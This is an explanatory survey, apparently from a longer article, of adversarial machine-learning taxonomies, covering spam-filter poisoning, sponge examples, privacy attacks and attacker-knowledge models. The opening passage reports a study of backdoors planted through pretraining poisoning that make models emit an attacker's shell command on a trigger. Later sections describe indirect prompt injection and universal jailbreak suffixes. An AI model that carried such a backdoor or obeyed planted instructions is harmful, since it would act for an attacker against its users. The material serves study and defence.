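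*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026) offers some evidence on harder targets, including models that turn requests into shell commands. The researchers poisoned 0.1% of the pre-training data, hundreds of times the share in Souly and colleagues' largest run, and measured the backdoor again after each later stage of training. The figures below are from one of their tests, in which the trigger was a rare string at a random position. They give the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over three runs, for the more effective of two kinds of poisoned text.

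| Parameters | After pre-training | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 3.1 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.8 | 8.7 | 8.7 | 4.8 |
| 4 billion | 1.1 | 16.2 | 16.4 | 12.5 |

With the other kind of poisoned text, success never averaged more than 0.3% in this test. Models trained on clean data never showed the behaviour, and poisoned models never produced the attacker's command in the shell-command test when the trigger was absent. Results varied a lot between runs, from 3.9% to 26.0% for the largest model after fine-tuning. The study fixed the poisoning rate, and larger models usually train on more text, so the increase with size may have occurred only because the larger models processed more poisoned documents.

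The low success rates suggest that a complex behaviour is much harder to plant than gibberish output, at least with a trigger that can appear anywhere in the prompt. Fine-tuning also does not reliably remove a backdoor. In the two larger models, the attack worked roughly ten times as often after fine-tuning as before, so a developer who tested only the pre-trained model would have greatly underestimated how often the attack works.

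## Security violation: integrity, availability and privacy

The security violation axis of the 2006 scheme classifies attacks by which property of the system they break. Barreno and colleagues gave it two values, integrity and availability. Privacy was added in 2011, and by 2025 NIST was using "integrity" and "availability" in different senses from the 2006 paper.

### From patterns of error to the attacker's objective

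In 2006 Barreno and colleagues defined integrity and availability violations by the errors they produce. An integrity attack results in "intrusion points being classified as normal" (false negatives). An availability attack causes "so many classification errors, both false negatives and false positives" that the system is effectively unusable. Availability was the broader class, since a detector that missed every intrusion would also be useless.

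In 2010, the same group (Barreno and colleagues) narrowed its definition of availability attacks to those that "cause denial of service, usually via false positives", while integrity attacks still worked through false negatives. Huang and colleagues included both versions of the availability definition in 2011, the older one in their list of definitions and the newer one in the explanation below it.

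NIST drops error types from its definitions. An availability breakdown disrupts other people's "timely and reliable access" to the system's services. An integrity violation forces the system to "misperform against its intended objectives" and produce output that serves the attacker's. Some such change was unavoidable because false positives and false negatives exist only where a system separates harmful inputs from harmless ones. A car's camera that reads an altered stop sign as a speed limit sign, for example, makes neither kind of error.

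Several attacks change category as a result. The table applies each document's wording, or its own placement where it gives one, to six attacks.

| Attack | 2006 | 2010 | NIST, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguising spam so that it passes the filter | Integrity | Integrity | Integrity |
| Corrupting training so that the filter blocks most legitimate mail | Availability | Availability | Availability |
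| Corrupting training so that the filter blocks one chosen legitimate message | No clear place | Availability | Integrity |
| Retraining a plant's detector to miss real attacks | Integrity | Integrity | Availability |
| Altering a stop sign so that a camera misreads it | No place | No place | Integrity |
| Sending an input that takes very long to process | No place | Availability | Availability |

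An attack that blocks one chosen message is the hardest to classify. Losing one message leaves the filter usable, so the attack doesn't meet the 2006 definition of an availability violation, and the error isn't a false negative either. Both of NIST's definitions seem to fit, because the filter gives the answer the attacker wants and the recipient loses access to a message. In practice, NIST divides poisoning attacks by how much they damage. Availability poisoning degrades the model on all samples, while targeted and backdoor poisoning change its answers on a small set and count as integrity violations.

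NIST describes the plant detector under availability poisoning, but the case seems to belong under integrity violations. A detector that stays silent during an attack produces the output the attacker wants, which is how NIST defines an integrity violation.

Defining violations by objective also makes real incidents harder to classify, because an analyst with correctly labelled logs can count errors but may have to guess what the attacker wanted. When Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016, users' messages poisoned it in less than 24 hours. Tay produced offensive text and Microsoft took it offline, so the attack was an integrity violation if the users wanted the first result and an availability breakdown if they wanted the second. An easier case comes from about the same time, when attackers sent millions of emails to shift Gmail's spam filter so that their later malicious messages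 would get through. That is an integrity violation under every definition.

### Poisoning SpamBayes

Barreno's group tested availability attacks on SpamBayes, which scores each word by how strongly it indicates spam, combines the scores and labels the message legitimate, unsure or spam. They assumed that the attacker can write any message body but has little control over the headers, and that the defender labels every attack message as spam before training on it. The attack depends on this labelling, because training then treats every word in the message as evidence of spam.

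In the dictionary attack, each message contains a very long list of words. Suppose a filter trains on 500 legitimate and 500 spam messages, and "invoice" appears in three of the legitimate ones and none of the spam. Ten attack messages containing the word raise its rate in spam to 10 in 510, about three times its rate in legitimate mail. A filter that compares only the two rates then gives a message containing "invoice" a 77% probability of being spam. For a word that appears in 300 legitimate messages and 150 spam messages, the same attack raises the probability only from 33% to 34%. Huang and colleagues describe the trade-off for the attacker, which is that rare words are the easiest to shift but also the least likely to appear in the victim's future mail.

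Barreno and colleagues drew inboxes of about 1,000 messages, half of them spam, from a public collection of 92,189 emails. The attacker controlled 1% of the training messages, or about ten. They compared three word lists: every possible token, the 90,000 most common words from Usenet discussion groups, and the dictionary of the Aspell spelling checker. The first is impractical but shows the worst case. They measured the effect on legitimate mail.

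| Training data | Delivered | Marked unsure | Blocked as spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 97% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| Aspell dictionary | 66% | 23% | 12% |
| Usenet words | 47% | 29% | 24% |
| Every token | 4.6% | 12% | 83% |

The Usenet list did more damage than the dictionary because it included slang and common misspellings. Under attack, the filter caught at least 98% of spam, up from 80% with no attack. The damage therefore did not come from false negatives, which the 2006 definition of availability includes.

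The defence they tried, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), measures what each new message does to the filter before accepting it. The defender trains one filter on 100 messages and a second on the same messages plus the candidate, then tests both on 100 other messages with known labels. After repeating this on other samples, the defender rejects the candidate if it reduces correct classifications by much more than an ordinary message does. The cut-off is three standard deviations below the median effect. (NIST's report expands the acronym as "Region of Non-Interest", which is not the name its inventors gave it.)

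RONI rejected every dictionary message, and the filter then delivered 95% of legitimate mail. But with no attack under way, RONI discarded 2.8% of legitimate messages and 3.1% of spam. Training took roughly a hundred times as long in an unoptimised version, and RONI might reject the first examples of a new kind of spam.

The focused attack targets one legitimate message that the attacker expects, such as a competitor's bid. The attacker guesses some of its words and sends spam containing them. These are the results for the target message, again with the attacker controlling 1% of the training data.

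| Share of words guessed | Delivered | Blocked | Delivered with RONI | Blocked with RONI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 0.0% | 79% | 2.7% |
| 30% | 30% | 5.2% | 36% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 23% | 19% | 20% |
| 90% | 0.0% | 79% | 20% | 62% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 86% | 21% | 66% |

The filter marked the remaining messages unsure. RONI removed only 7% of the attack messages when the attacker guessed a tenth of the words, and 25% when the attacker knew them all. The test messages probably had little in common with the target, so the filter's accuracy on them hardly changed.

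This result gives some support to NIST's decision to classify such attacks under integrity. NIST notes that defenders can usually detect availability poisoning by monitoring accuracy, and calls targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against". By that standard, the focused attack belongs with the targeted ones, although it was introduced as an availability attack.

The 2010 paper reports no integrity attack on SpamBayes. The group assumed that the defender labels all attack messages as spam, and noted that integrity attacks would be easier for an attacker who could get messages labelled as legitimate. Huang and colleagues describe an integrity attack that the group carried out on another learner, which detects abnormal traffic on a backbone network.

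That detector uses principal component analysis to find the few directions in which traffic across the network's links varies most. It treats variation in those directions as normal and looks for anomalies in the rest. The attacker adds extra traffic, or chaff, along the route of a planned flood. The chaff increases the variance on that route and shifts the normal directions towards it, which makes the later flood harder to detect. In a gradual version called Boiling Frog, the attacker increases the chaff by a fixed factor each week while the operator keeps retraining the detector. Weekly growth of 5% or 15% greatly increased the share of missed attacks within a few weeks, while growth of 1% or 2% took many weeks but was less conspicuous. After ten weeks, 15% growth quadruples the chaff, while 1% growth adds only about a tenth.

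Their defence, Antidote, replaced variance with a measure of spread based on medians, which a few extreme values can't move far. Antidote substantially reduced the effect of the chaff. RONI needs labelled test examples, so it would have been awkward to use with this detector, which learns from unlabelled traffic.

### Attacks that exhaust computation

An energy-latency attack makes a model use more time or electricity than it should. The best-known form uses inputs called sponge examples, which Shumailov and colleagues introduced and named in 2020. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* summarises two ways in which these work. The first targets chips that save work by skipping multiplications by zero. Many neural networks contain units that output zero when the sum of their inputs is negative, and *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024)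 describes how an attacker can craft an image that makes more units output non-zero values, so that the chip skips fewer multiplications. The second uses the fact that two inputs of the same size can need very different amounts of work. For instance, a translation model that writes its output one token at a time runs longer if something in the input makes it write more.

Sponge examples increase a model's energy use and delay without changing the predicted class. According to *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026), they increased both about 30-fold on language models whose internals the attacker knew. A single input to a commercial translation service raised its response time from about a millisecond to several seconds. If one server handles requests in turn at a millisecond each, a request that takes three seconds delays about 3,000 others.

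These attacks can also be slow to prepare. An attacker without access to the model's internals typically generates inputs with a genetic algorithm, keeping those that use the most energy or time. The survey *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) notes that this search slows down as it finds better sponges, because the target takes longer to answer each one. An attacker with access to the model can follow gradients instead, which is more efficient but still takes a lot of computation.

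Sponge examples don't fit the 2006 definition of availability, because a model that gives the right answer late has made no classification error. The 2010 wording allowed for them with the word "usually". Barreno and colleagues imagined a spammer sending many emails with images to overload a filter that used computationally intensive image processing. They thought such attacks were uncommon because an attacker who wants to deny service but cannot influence training usually has easier methods. NIST's definition is based on timely access, so it covers sponge examples, but only when they slow the service for other people. It does not mention financial harm, such as a request that costs the operator 30 times as much but delays nobody.

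Attackers can also plant the same effect during training. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attacker who controls a few model updates can make a model slower and more power-hungry on every input, almost cancelling the benefit of specialised hardware. The attacker might gain that control if the victim outsources training or trains with many untrusted devices. *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning* (2023) describes the loss of accuracy as unnoticeable. This is an exception to NIST's remark that defenders can usually spot availability poisoning from accuracy figures, and RONI would miss it for the same reason. To detect the attack, an operator would have to measure energy use and response time. Cinà and colleagues concluded that repairing the model may be too expensive for most users.

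### When privacy became a third violation

The 2006 paper mentions the idea of a privacy attack but doesn't give it a category. In a passage on what an adversary can observe, Barreno and colleagues say that knowledge of the decision boundary may let an adversary "infer confidential information about the training set". They also list making the learner report information about its internal state as something an attack might do.

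The 2010 paper still has two violations, integrity and availability. Barreno and colleagues mention leakage as a topic for future research, noting that a spam filter's treatment of certain keywords may reveal the contents or senders of a person's usual mail. They wanted a theory that could measure the value of leaked information, since nine digits of a social security number matter more than nine digits of a postal code.

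Huang and colleagues added privacy as the third violation in October 2011. They defined it as the adversary obtaining information from the learner, "compromising the secrecy or privacy of the system's users". Researchers in other fields had already studied privacy attacks and defences. Dinur and Nissim published their attack on private databases in 2003, and Dwork defined differential privacy, the main defence, in 2006.

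### Four privacy attacks

**Membership inference** determines whether a particular record was in the training data. Revealing this can be harmful in itself, for example when the data come from patients with a rare disease. The simplest method uses the fact that training reduces a model's error on its training examples. The attacker measures the model's error on the record and guesses "member" if it is below the average for training examples. Another method, which needs more computation, trains thousands of "shadow" models on similar data, some with a given record and some without, and learns to tell the two groups apart. NIST reports that the two methods have similar precision when the attacker must keep false positives rare. Later attacks need fewer shadow models, and some work even if the attacker sees only the predicted label.

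Differential privacy puts a limit on how well any such attack can do. It requires the training algorithm $M$ to be random, and for any two datasets $D_1$ and $D_2$ that differ in one record, and any output $t$,

$$\log\frac{\Pr(M(D_1)=t)}{\Pr(M(D_2)=t)} \le \varepsilon$$

The attacker therefore can't say "member" more than $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as often when the record is present as when it is absent. If presence and absence are equally likely beforehand, the guess is right at most $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$ of the time, which is 52.5% for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 73% for $\varepsilon = 1$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ requires more noise, which makes the results less accurate, so practitioners often choose large values. NIST gives $\varepsilon = 19.61$ for the 2020 US census, and under the formula an attacker could then be wrong as rarely as about three times in a billion. Real attackers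 may be right far less often than this limit allows, so NIST recommends also testing for leaks, for example by planting distinctive artificial records and checking whether the model reveals them.

**Data reconstruction** recovers the content of records from released statistics or from a model. Suppose a database holds one secret bit for each person, and its owner will report how many people in any chosen group have a 1, with an error of at most $E$. The attacker asks about every group and then finds any database consistent with all the answers. Some number $k$ of people have a 1 in this candidate database but a 0 in the real one. For that group, the candidate's count is $k$ and the true count is 0. Both are within $E$ of the reported answer, so $k$ is at most $2E$. The same argument limits the opposite mistakes, so the candidate is wrong about at most $4E$ people. With 10,000 people and errors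 of up to 50, the attacker recovers at least 98% of the bits.

Asking about every group takes $2^n$ questions for $n$ people, but later researchers reduced this to a polynomial number. Huang and colleagues summarize Dinur and Nissim as showing that an attacker can recover nearly all of the database if the noise grows more slowly than $\sqrt{n}$. The US Census Bureau's large-scale study of reconstruction led it to adopt differential privacy for the 2020 census.

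Attacks on trained models have so far needed stronger assumptions. One attack described by NIST recovers a training record if the attacker already knows all the others, and another requires access to the model's parameters. Model inversion, an earlier technique, produces a typical example of a class but not an actual record.

In **property inference**, an attacker learns a fact about the training data as a whole, such as the share of records with a sensitive attribute. Researchers usually test it by training models on data with two different shares and having the attacker tell the models apart. According to NIST, Chaudhuri and colleagues recovered the exact share, and found that poisoning the training data with examples of the property made the inference easier. Using poisoning this way is an example of what Huang and colleagues had called a causative privacy attack.

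Differential privacy has not worked well against property inference because its guarantee weakens with each record that differs between two datasets. If 30% of 10,000 records have the attribute in one dataset and 40% in another, the two differ in 1,000 records. A guarantee of $\varepsilon = 0.1$ for one record then becomes $\varepsilon = 100$ for all 1,000, which is no protection.

**Model extraction** recovers information about a model by querying it. A linear filter that returns its numerical score is easy to copy. The score of an empty message is the constant term, and the score of a one-word message is the constant term plus that word's weight, so an attacker can copy a filter with 50,000 words in 50,001 queries. Tramèr and colleagues carried out the first such attacks on commercial prediction services, against models that included logistic regression, decision trees and neural networks.

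NIST cites Jagielski and colleagues for the claims that exact extraction is impossible and that even finding a model with equivalent behaviour is NP-hard. The first claim fails for the linear filter but is more plausible for neural networks, where swapping two internal units changes the list of parameters without changing any answers. NP-hardness describes the worst case, and NIST lists methods that calculate a network's weights algebraically or read them from a chip's electromagnetic emissions. Operators can limit queries or look for suspicious ones, but NIST warns that determined attackers can get around both defences.

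### Privacy or confidentiality

NIST acknowledges that traditional security taxonomies prefer the term "confidentiality", but it chose "privacy" because researchers in adversarial machine learning tend to use that word both for leaks about a model and for leaks of training data. NIST also uses "data confidentiality" in a narrower sense, for the use of cryptography to protect data during training. A model trained that way can still leak its data through its answers, so using "confidentiality" for both meanings would cause confusion.

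NIST explains in a footnote that "privacy violation" here means the loss of confidential information about a model, and that harm to individuals may or may not follow. Membership inference harms the people in the data, while extraction harms the company that owns the model. Differential privacy limits membership inference, but NIST says it gives no guarantee against extraction. Under the 2011 definition, which concerns the system's users, extraction alone would not have been a privacy violation. Property inference is also hard to classify, because the share of a company's customers with some attribute may be a trade secret without revealing anything about any one customer.

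The best argument for a single category is that one leak can lead to another, since an attacker who extracts a model's parameters may then be able to reconstruct training records from them. But this would justify grouping the attacks under either "privacy" or "confidentiality", and "confidentiality" would have been more accurate. An organisation that uses the NIST categories to decide who handles an incident should check which kind of leak has occurred before calling its privacy officer.

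### Clean-label poisoning

In clean-label poisoning, the attacker can add or change training examples but cannot choose their labels. For example, anyone can submit files to a service that collects malware samples, but anti-virus tools label them. NIST lists clean-label poisoning under both availability and integrity, with the same identifier in both places.

Researchers have built both kinds. To damage a classifier generally, an attacker can train a generative model to add noise to correctly labelled examples so that a network trained on them performs badly. To change one answer, Shafahi and colleagues used a method called feature collision. The attacker has a target image $t$, such as a particular cat that the model should call a dog, and starts from an ordinary dog picture $b$. The attacker then looks for an image $x$ that minimises

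$$\lVert g(x) - g(t)\rVert^2 + \beta\,\lVert x - b\rVert^2$$

where $g$ gives the network's internal representation of an image and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms. The result still looks like the dog, so a careful person labels it "dog", but the network represents it almost as it does the cat. Training on it moves the decision boundary so that the cat falls on the dog side.

The SpamBayes experiments also fit this description, although they came before the term. The attacker did not control the labels, and the defender correctly labeled the attack messages as spam. Reordering the words of an advertisement into a harmless message, as in the watch example from the same group, also needs only correct labels, but its purpose is to get spam delivered rather than to block legitimate mail.

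The double listing is therefore consistent with the three-way split. "Clean-label" describes what the attacker can do, and NIST elsewhere treats the lack of control over labels as a matter of capability. Once an analyst knows the goal of a particular clean-label attack, it usually belongs in one category.

Attacks of intermediate breadth are harder to classify. NIST treats subpopulation poisoning, which makes a model fail on every member of a group that shares certain features, as a form of targeted poisoning and therefore an integrity violation. This seems reasonable if the group is 1% of a bank's customers. If it is 60%, most customers can no longer rely on the system, which is close to what NIST means by an availability breakdown. NIST gives no group size at which the category changes.

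## Specificity, and the eight kinds of attack in the 2006 table

The third axis of the 2006 scheme, specificity, measures how broad the attacker's target is. Barreno and colleagues called it "a continuous spectrum". A targeted attacker focuses on one point or a small set of points, such as a single exploit that has to get past the detector. An indiscriminate attacker has a flexible goal that covers a very general class of points, such as "any false negative". Poisoning that makes a model fail for one group of customers lies between the two.

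In 2010 Barreno and colleagues linked the specificity axis to the cost function in their two games. The defender's cost is high only for errors on a few inputs in a targeted attack, and is spread over a broad range of inputs in an indiscriminate one.

### The eight cells

Three axes with two values each give eight kinds of attack. The table lists the attacker's goal for each kind, along with the defences that Barreno and colleagues proposed in 2006. The examples come from their 2006 and 2010 papers.

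| Kind of attack | Attacker's goal | Example | Proposed defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causative, integrity, targeted | Get one chosen intrusion accepted | Moving a spherical detector until it accepts a particular exploit | Regularisation, randomisation |
| Causative, integrity, indiscriminate | Get at least one intrusion accepted | Mistraining a filter so that any one of many versions of an advertisement passes | Regularisation |
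| Causative, availability, targeted | Make the system unusable for one person or service | Teaching a worm detector to block one service's traffic | Regularisation, randomisation |
| Causative, availability, indiscriminate | Make the learner unusable | Sending a spam filter whole dictionaries | Regularisation |
| Exploratory, integrity, targeted | Find an accepted intrusion among a small set | Rewording one chosen advertisement until it passes | Information hiding, randomisation |
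| Exploratory, integrity, indiscriminate | Find any accepted intrusion | Encrypting hostile traffic so that its statistics match normal traffic | Information hiding |
| Exploratory, availability, targeted | Find a set of points that the learner misclassifies | Faking intrusions from a legitimate computer so that the system blocks it | Information hiding |
| Exploratory, availability, indiscriminate | Empty | Empty | Empty |

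The worm detector in the third row is Autograph, which writes its own blocking rules. It looks for computers that scan the network, as infected machines do, and derives rules from the traffic those computers send. Chung and Mok described how an attacker could scan the network so that Autograph treated the attacker's machine as infected. The attacker could then send packets that resembled legitimate requests to a chosen service, and Autograph would learn to block the real requests too.

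An indiscriminate goal is easy in the integrity rows and demanding in the availability rows. Suppose a spammer has 100 advertisements and each independently has a 1% chance of passing the filter. A spammer who must deliver one particular advertisement succeeds 1% of the time. A spammer who only needs any one of the 100 to get through succeeds $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%, of the time, although so many attempts may look suspicious. In an indiscriminate availability attack, an attacker who wants to make the filter unusable has to cause errors on a large share of everyone's mail.

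### The proposed defences

Regularisation, the proposal for every causative attack, changes what training minimises. The defender chooses the rule $f$ that minimises

$$\sum_i \ell\bigl(f(x_i), y_i\bigr) + \lambda J(f)$$

The first term measures errors on the training examples, and $J(f)$ penalizes complicated rules. A large $\lambda$ reduces the influence of honest examples as well as planted ones. The defender can use $J$ to build in prior knowledge, such as a reasonable guess at the parameters, so that the rule depends less on data an attacker may have tampered with.

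Barreno and colleagues proposed randomisation only against targeted attacks. A targeted attacker needs the boundary to fall on the right side of one point, so a small unexpected movement can make the attack fail. For the sphere with 100 honest points, moving the centre three radii takes at least 1,909 attack points. If the defender shifts the boundary by a secret random amount of up to half a radius, an attacker who wants to be certain of success must allow for 3.5 radii, which takes at least 3,212 points. An attacker who would accept any misclassified point is less affected, because there will probably be some wherever the boundary lies. Randomisation also causes more errors on ordinary data, and how much of it to use was an open problem.

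In 2010 Barreno and colleagues considered a filter that answers at random, with probabilities that depend on the message. They expected this to suit only a few situations, because an attacker could still recover the same information with more queries.

Information hiding means keeping the training data, the features or the decision boundary secret. Barreno and colleagues doubted how much secrecy a defender could achieve, since an attacker who understands the problem can guess much of what the training data contain. Secrecy can also reduce the data available for training. A detector that each organisation trains for itself is harder to study, but it is trained on fewer attacks than a shared one and learns about new intrusions later. An attacker with access to a shared detector, however, can test an intrusion before using it.

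They also suggested deceiving the attacker. A defender could make it seem that the training set lacked a particular intrusion, then watch for a rise in attempts to use it. They noted that this reverses the roles, because the attacker now learns from corrupted data and faces something like a targeted causative integrity attack.

The 2006 paper left the question of how well all these defences work to future research. The proposed defences vary mostly with an attack's influence and specificity, and hardly differ between integrity and availability attacks. Later experiments on SpamBayes confirmed that specificity matters, since the RONI defence stopped the indiscriminate dictionary attack but not the targeted attack.

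### The empty cell

The last cell may have been empty because the 2006 definitions required an availability attack to work through classification errors. A spammer who controls only their own messages has no obvious way to make an unchanged filter block everyone else's.

In 2010 Barreno and colleagues used a flood of email as the example for the cell. The attacker sends a large spam campaign with the victims' addresses in the "From" field, and the victims' real mail is lost among bounced messages, holiday replies and angry responses. The attack is targeted if the spammer wants to flood one particular inbox, and indiscriminate if any of several would serve, for example within one organisation. But the filter makes no mistake, since the replies are not spam, and the flood would work just as well on an inbox with no filter. The group also placed ordinary denial-of-service attacks in the exploratory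 availability cells.

Later attacks fit the cell better. Sponge examples exploit the model's computation, although they cause no classification errors. In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material that a generative system will read, and the instructions can make the system's answers useless. NIST describes planted text that tells a model to replace characters with look-alikes, which breaks later steps that depend on the text. It also describes planted text that tells a model to begin every sentence with a marker that ends the output, so the user receives nothing.

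If the attacker plants the text in one person's mailbox, the attack is targeted. If the attacker plants it in a document collection that a whole company searches, it affects everyone whose question retrieves it. The second case is a broad exploratory attack on availability, provided the analyst treats the language model alone, without its documents, as the learner.

### Which inputs, and which wrong output

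A spam filter can misclassify a given message in only one way, but a classifier with ten classes can misclassify an input in nine. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues therefore added a second kind of specificity in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017). Attack specificity still describes whose inputs, or which inputs, the attacker wants the model to get wrong. Error specificity is "specific" if the attacker wants a particular wrong class and "generic" if any wrong class will do. Biggio and Roli, two of the paper's co-authors, included the same division in their survey of the field, *Wild Patterns* (2017).

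The mathematics of poisoning shows how the two kinds differ. Let $D_c$ be the examples that the attacker plants and $\hat w$ the parameters that training produces when they are present. The attacker also has a separate set of clean examples, $D_{\text{val}}$, on which to measure the result, and $L$ is the model's error on a set. To cause generic errors, the attacker solves

$$\max_{D_c}\ L(D_{\text{val}}, \hat w)$$

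To cause specific errors, the attacker replaces the labels in $D_{\text{val}}$ with the desired wrong answers, which gives a new set $D'_{\text{val}}$, and solves

$$\min_{D_c}\ L(D'_{\text{val}}, \hat w)$$

The new labels determine which errors the model should make. If the attacker relabels only some of the examples and leaves the true labels on the rest, the attack also targets only some inputs, because the planted data must preserve the model's normal behaviour on the others.

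### Three meanings of "targeted"

Consider an online marketplace that uses an image classifier to sort sellers' photographs into categories such as shoes, toys and weapons. People in the field could call an attack on it "targeted" for any of these reasons:

| Meaning | Example | Where the meaning occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen output | Altering photographs so that the classifier labels them "toy" | NIST, on evasion |
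| Chosen victim input | Making the classifier mislabel one particular photograph of a shoe | The 2006 scheme, and NIST on poisoning |
| Chosen victim | Making the classifier mislabel whatever one seller uploads | The 2006 scheme, on availability, and Biggio and Roli |

The same attack can be targeted in one sense and untargeted in the other. Suppose an attacker alters one particular photograph of a shoe and doesn't care which wrong label it receives. This attack is targeted under the 2006 scheme because the attacker has chosen the input, but untargeted under NIST's usage for evasion because the attacker has not chosen the output. Muñoz-González and colleagues and Biggio and Roli both noticed this conflict in an earlier paper's terms and chose not to use "targeted" for a chosen output.

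Whether the attacker needs a particular output also affects the difficulty of the attack. DeepFool, an untargeted method in NIST's list, approximates the network near an image with a linear model. In a linear model that gives class $k$ the score $s_k$ with weights $w_k$, an image of class $y$ lies at a distance of

$$\frac{s_y - s_k}{\lVert w_y - w_k\rVert}$$

from the boundary with class $k$. An attacker who will accept any wrong label can head for the nearest boundary. If "toy" is 0.5 units away and "weapon" is 3 units away, an attacker who needs "weapon" must make a change six times as large. Success rates for the two kinds of attack are therefore not comparable, even when both use the same model and the same limit on the size of the change.

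### Universal attacks

Most evasion methods calculate a new change for each input. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues showed how to construct a single small change, called a universal perturbation, that causes errors when added to most images. They adjusted it repeatedly over a sample of images, and it also worked on networks with other architectures. NIST classes this as a functional attack, meaning one that the attacker optimises for a set of data rather than for each data point. Researchers have also found a universal evasion attack on Cylance's commercial malware detector.

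Language models have a similar weakness. An attacker can search for a string of text that, added before or after almost any request, makes the model begin its answer with agreement, such as the word "Sure". According to NIST, these universal prefixes and suffixes also work on models other than the one used to find them, so an attacker can develop a suffix on a model whose parameters are public and then use it on a commercial service. NIST calls an attack "universal" if it works across many queries and "transferable" if it works on other models, and an attack can be either one without the other.

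Universal perturbations and universal suffixes both work on a broad range of inputs, but they usually differ in error specificity. The perturbation only has to cause some wrong label, while the attacker designs the suffix to produce a particular kind of answer. The attacker also adds the suffix to their own requests, so they choose which ones will succeed.

A universal perturbation could do more general damage if the attacker could add it to other people's inputs. Suppose someone fixed a transparent sheet printed with the perturbation over a camera that many people use. If it still worked when the angle and lighting changed, the model would misclassify most of what the camera recorded, although nobody had tampered with its training. This matches the empty cell in the 2006 table more closely than a flood of email does, because the learner itself makes so many errors that it becomes useless.

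### How NIST treats specificity

The 2025 NIST report classifies attacks by the type of system, the stage of learning, and the attacker's objectives, capabilities and knowledge. Specificity is not one of its dimensions, although it still appears in names such as "targeted poisoning" and in the description of availability poisoning as "indiscriminate degradation" of a model.

For poisoning, NIST's split between broad damage (availability) and narrow damage (integrity) merges specificity with the security violation. Only two of the 2006 table's four causative cells fit this split naturally. Chung and Mok's attack, which denies access to one service, has no class of its own, and neither does mistraining a detector to accept any intrusion. Backdoors are also awkward to place, because NIST describes them as affecting a small set of samples, yet an attacker can put the trigger on any image.

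There is a good argument for dropping the specificity axis. Barreno and colleagues placed ten published works in their 2010 table, and seven appeared in both the targeted and the indiscriminate rows. Lowd and Meek's good words, for instance, can help get one chosen advertisement or any advertisement past a spam filter. Specificity often depends on how somebody uses a technique, so a list of techniques can reasonably leave it out. It is also a spectrum, so any dividing line NIST drew would have been arbitrary.

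This mainly causes problems for people who record and respond to incidents. In NIST's terms, a seller who disguises one photograph and a vandal who puts a universal pattern over a shared camera have both carried out evasion. The first attack may barely change the model's overall accuracy, while the second would noticeably lower it at once. Someone keeping an incident log could record the difference by adding three fields to the NIST category: which inputs the model got wrong, whose they were, and whether the attacker needed a particular wrong answer.

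## What the attacker knows and what the attacker can change

Two attackers in the same cell of the 2006 table can have very different chances of success. In the focused attack on SpamBayes, an attacker who guessed only a tenth of the words in a competitor's bid did little harm, while one who knew every word always kept the bid out of the inbox. Both had the same goal and controlled the same share of the training data, and differed only in what they knew. Attackers also differ in what they can change.

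### A public algorithm and partly secret data

In their 2006 scheme, Barreno and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the learning algorithm. Huang and colleagues defended this assumption in 2011 with Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system's security should not depend on unrealistic expectations of secrecy. The assumption was true for SpamBayes, because anyone could download the source code. Huang and colleagues also warned that a defender may be too pessimistic in always planning for an attacker who knows the algorithm, the features and all the data, and who can therefore rebuild the classifier exactly.

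They therefore considered the three kinds of knowledge separately. A defender might keep the features secret, but many are standard, such as single words in a text filter, and an attacker can often approximate unusual features with simpler ones. The training data are easier to protect, because organisations usually guard their users' data anyway. Even so, a spammer knows some of a filter's training data because they sent it.

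Tests on the backbone traffic detector measured how much knowledge helps an attacker. An uninformed attacker adds extra traffic, called chaff, at random. A locally informed attacker sees how much traffic is passing through the link where the chaff enters. A globally informed attacker knows the traffic on every link, including future traffic. No real attacker could know this, but the case shows how much harm the method could do. The locally informed attacker raised the share of floods the detector missed from 3.67% to 28% by adding 10% to the average traffic.

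Huang and colleagues also described two models of what an attacker can change. In the insertion model, the attacker completely controls a small number of data points, like a spammer who writes whole messages but can't change anyone else's. In the alteration model, the attacker can change any or all of the data points, but only by a limited amount. The traffic detector fits the alteration model because each of its data points is all the traffic in one time window, including other people's. A defender measures an insertion attack by the number of points it needs and an alteration attack by the size of the change.

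The features also affect how much damage an attacker can do. A word is either in a message or not, so no single word can do much damage, but one message can contain a whole dictionary. The traffic detector had only 54 features, one for each network link, and the attacker could raise a few of them to the capacity of their links.

Some limits on the attacker depend on who uses the system. Outsiders can usually create only malicious examples. SpamBayes was meant for individuals and small organisations, who have no reason to deliberately mislabel their own mail. If the same filter ran on a web mail service, some of its many users might be spammers, who could mark their own advertisements as legitimate.

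### Knowledge as a list of four things

Biggio and Roli wrote the attacker's knowledge as

$$\theta = (D, X, f, w)$$

where $D$ is the training data, $X$ the set of features, $f$ the learning algorithm (including the objective that it minimises) and $w$ the trained parameters. An earlier version of this model, in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), had five components. An attacker who lacks one of the four can substitute an estimate, such as data from a similar source or a surrogate, which is a stand-in model that the attacker trains.

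| Setting | Training data | Features | Algorithm | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge (white-box) | Known | Known | Known | Known |
| Limited knowledge, surrogate data (grey-box) | Estimated | Known | Known | Estimated |
| Limited knowledge, surrogate learner (grey-box) | Estimated | Known | Estimated | Estimated |
| Zero knowledge (black-box) | Estimated | Estimated | Estimated | Estimated |

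Even these co-authors do not use the names quite consistently. The poisoning paper by Muñoz-González and colleagues uses "surrogate learner" for an attacker who knows the training data, perhaps because they are public, but not the algorithm.

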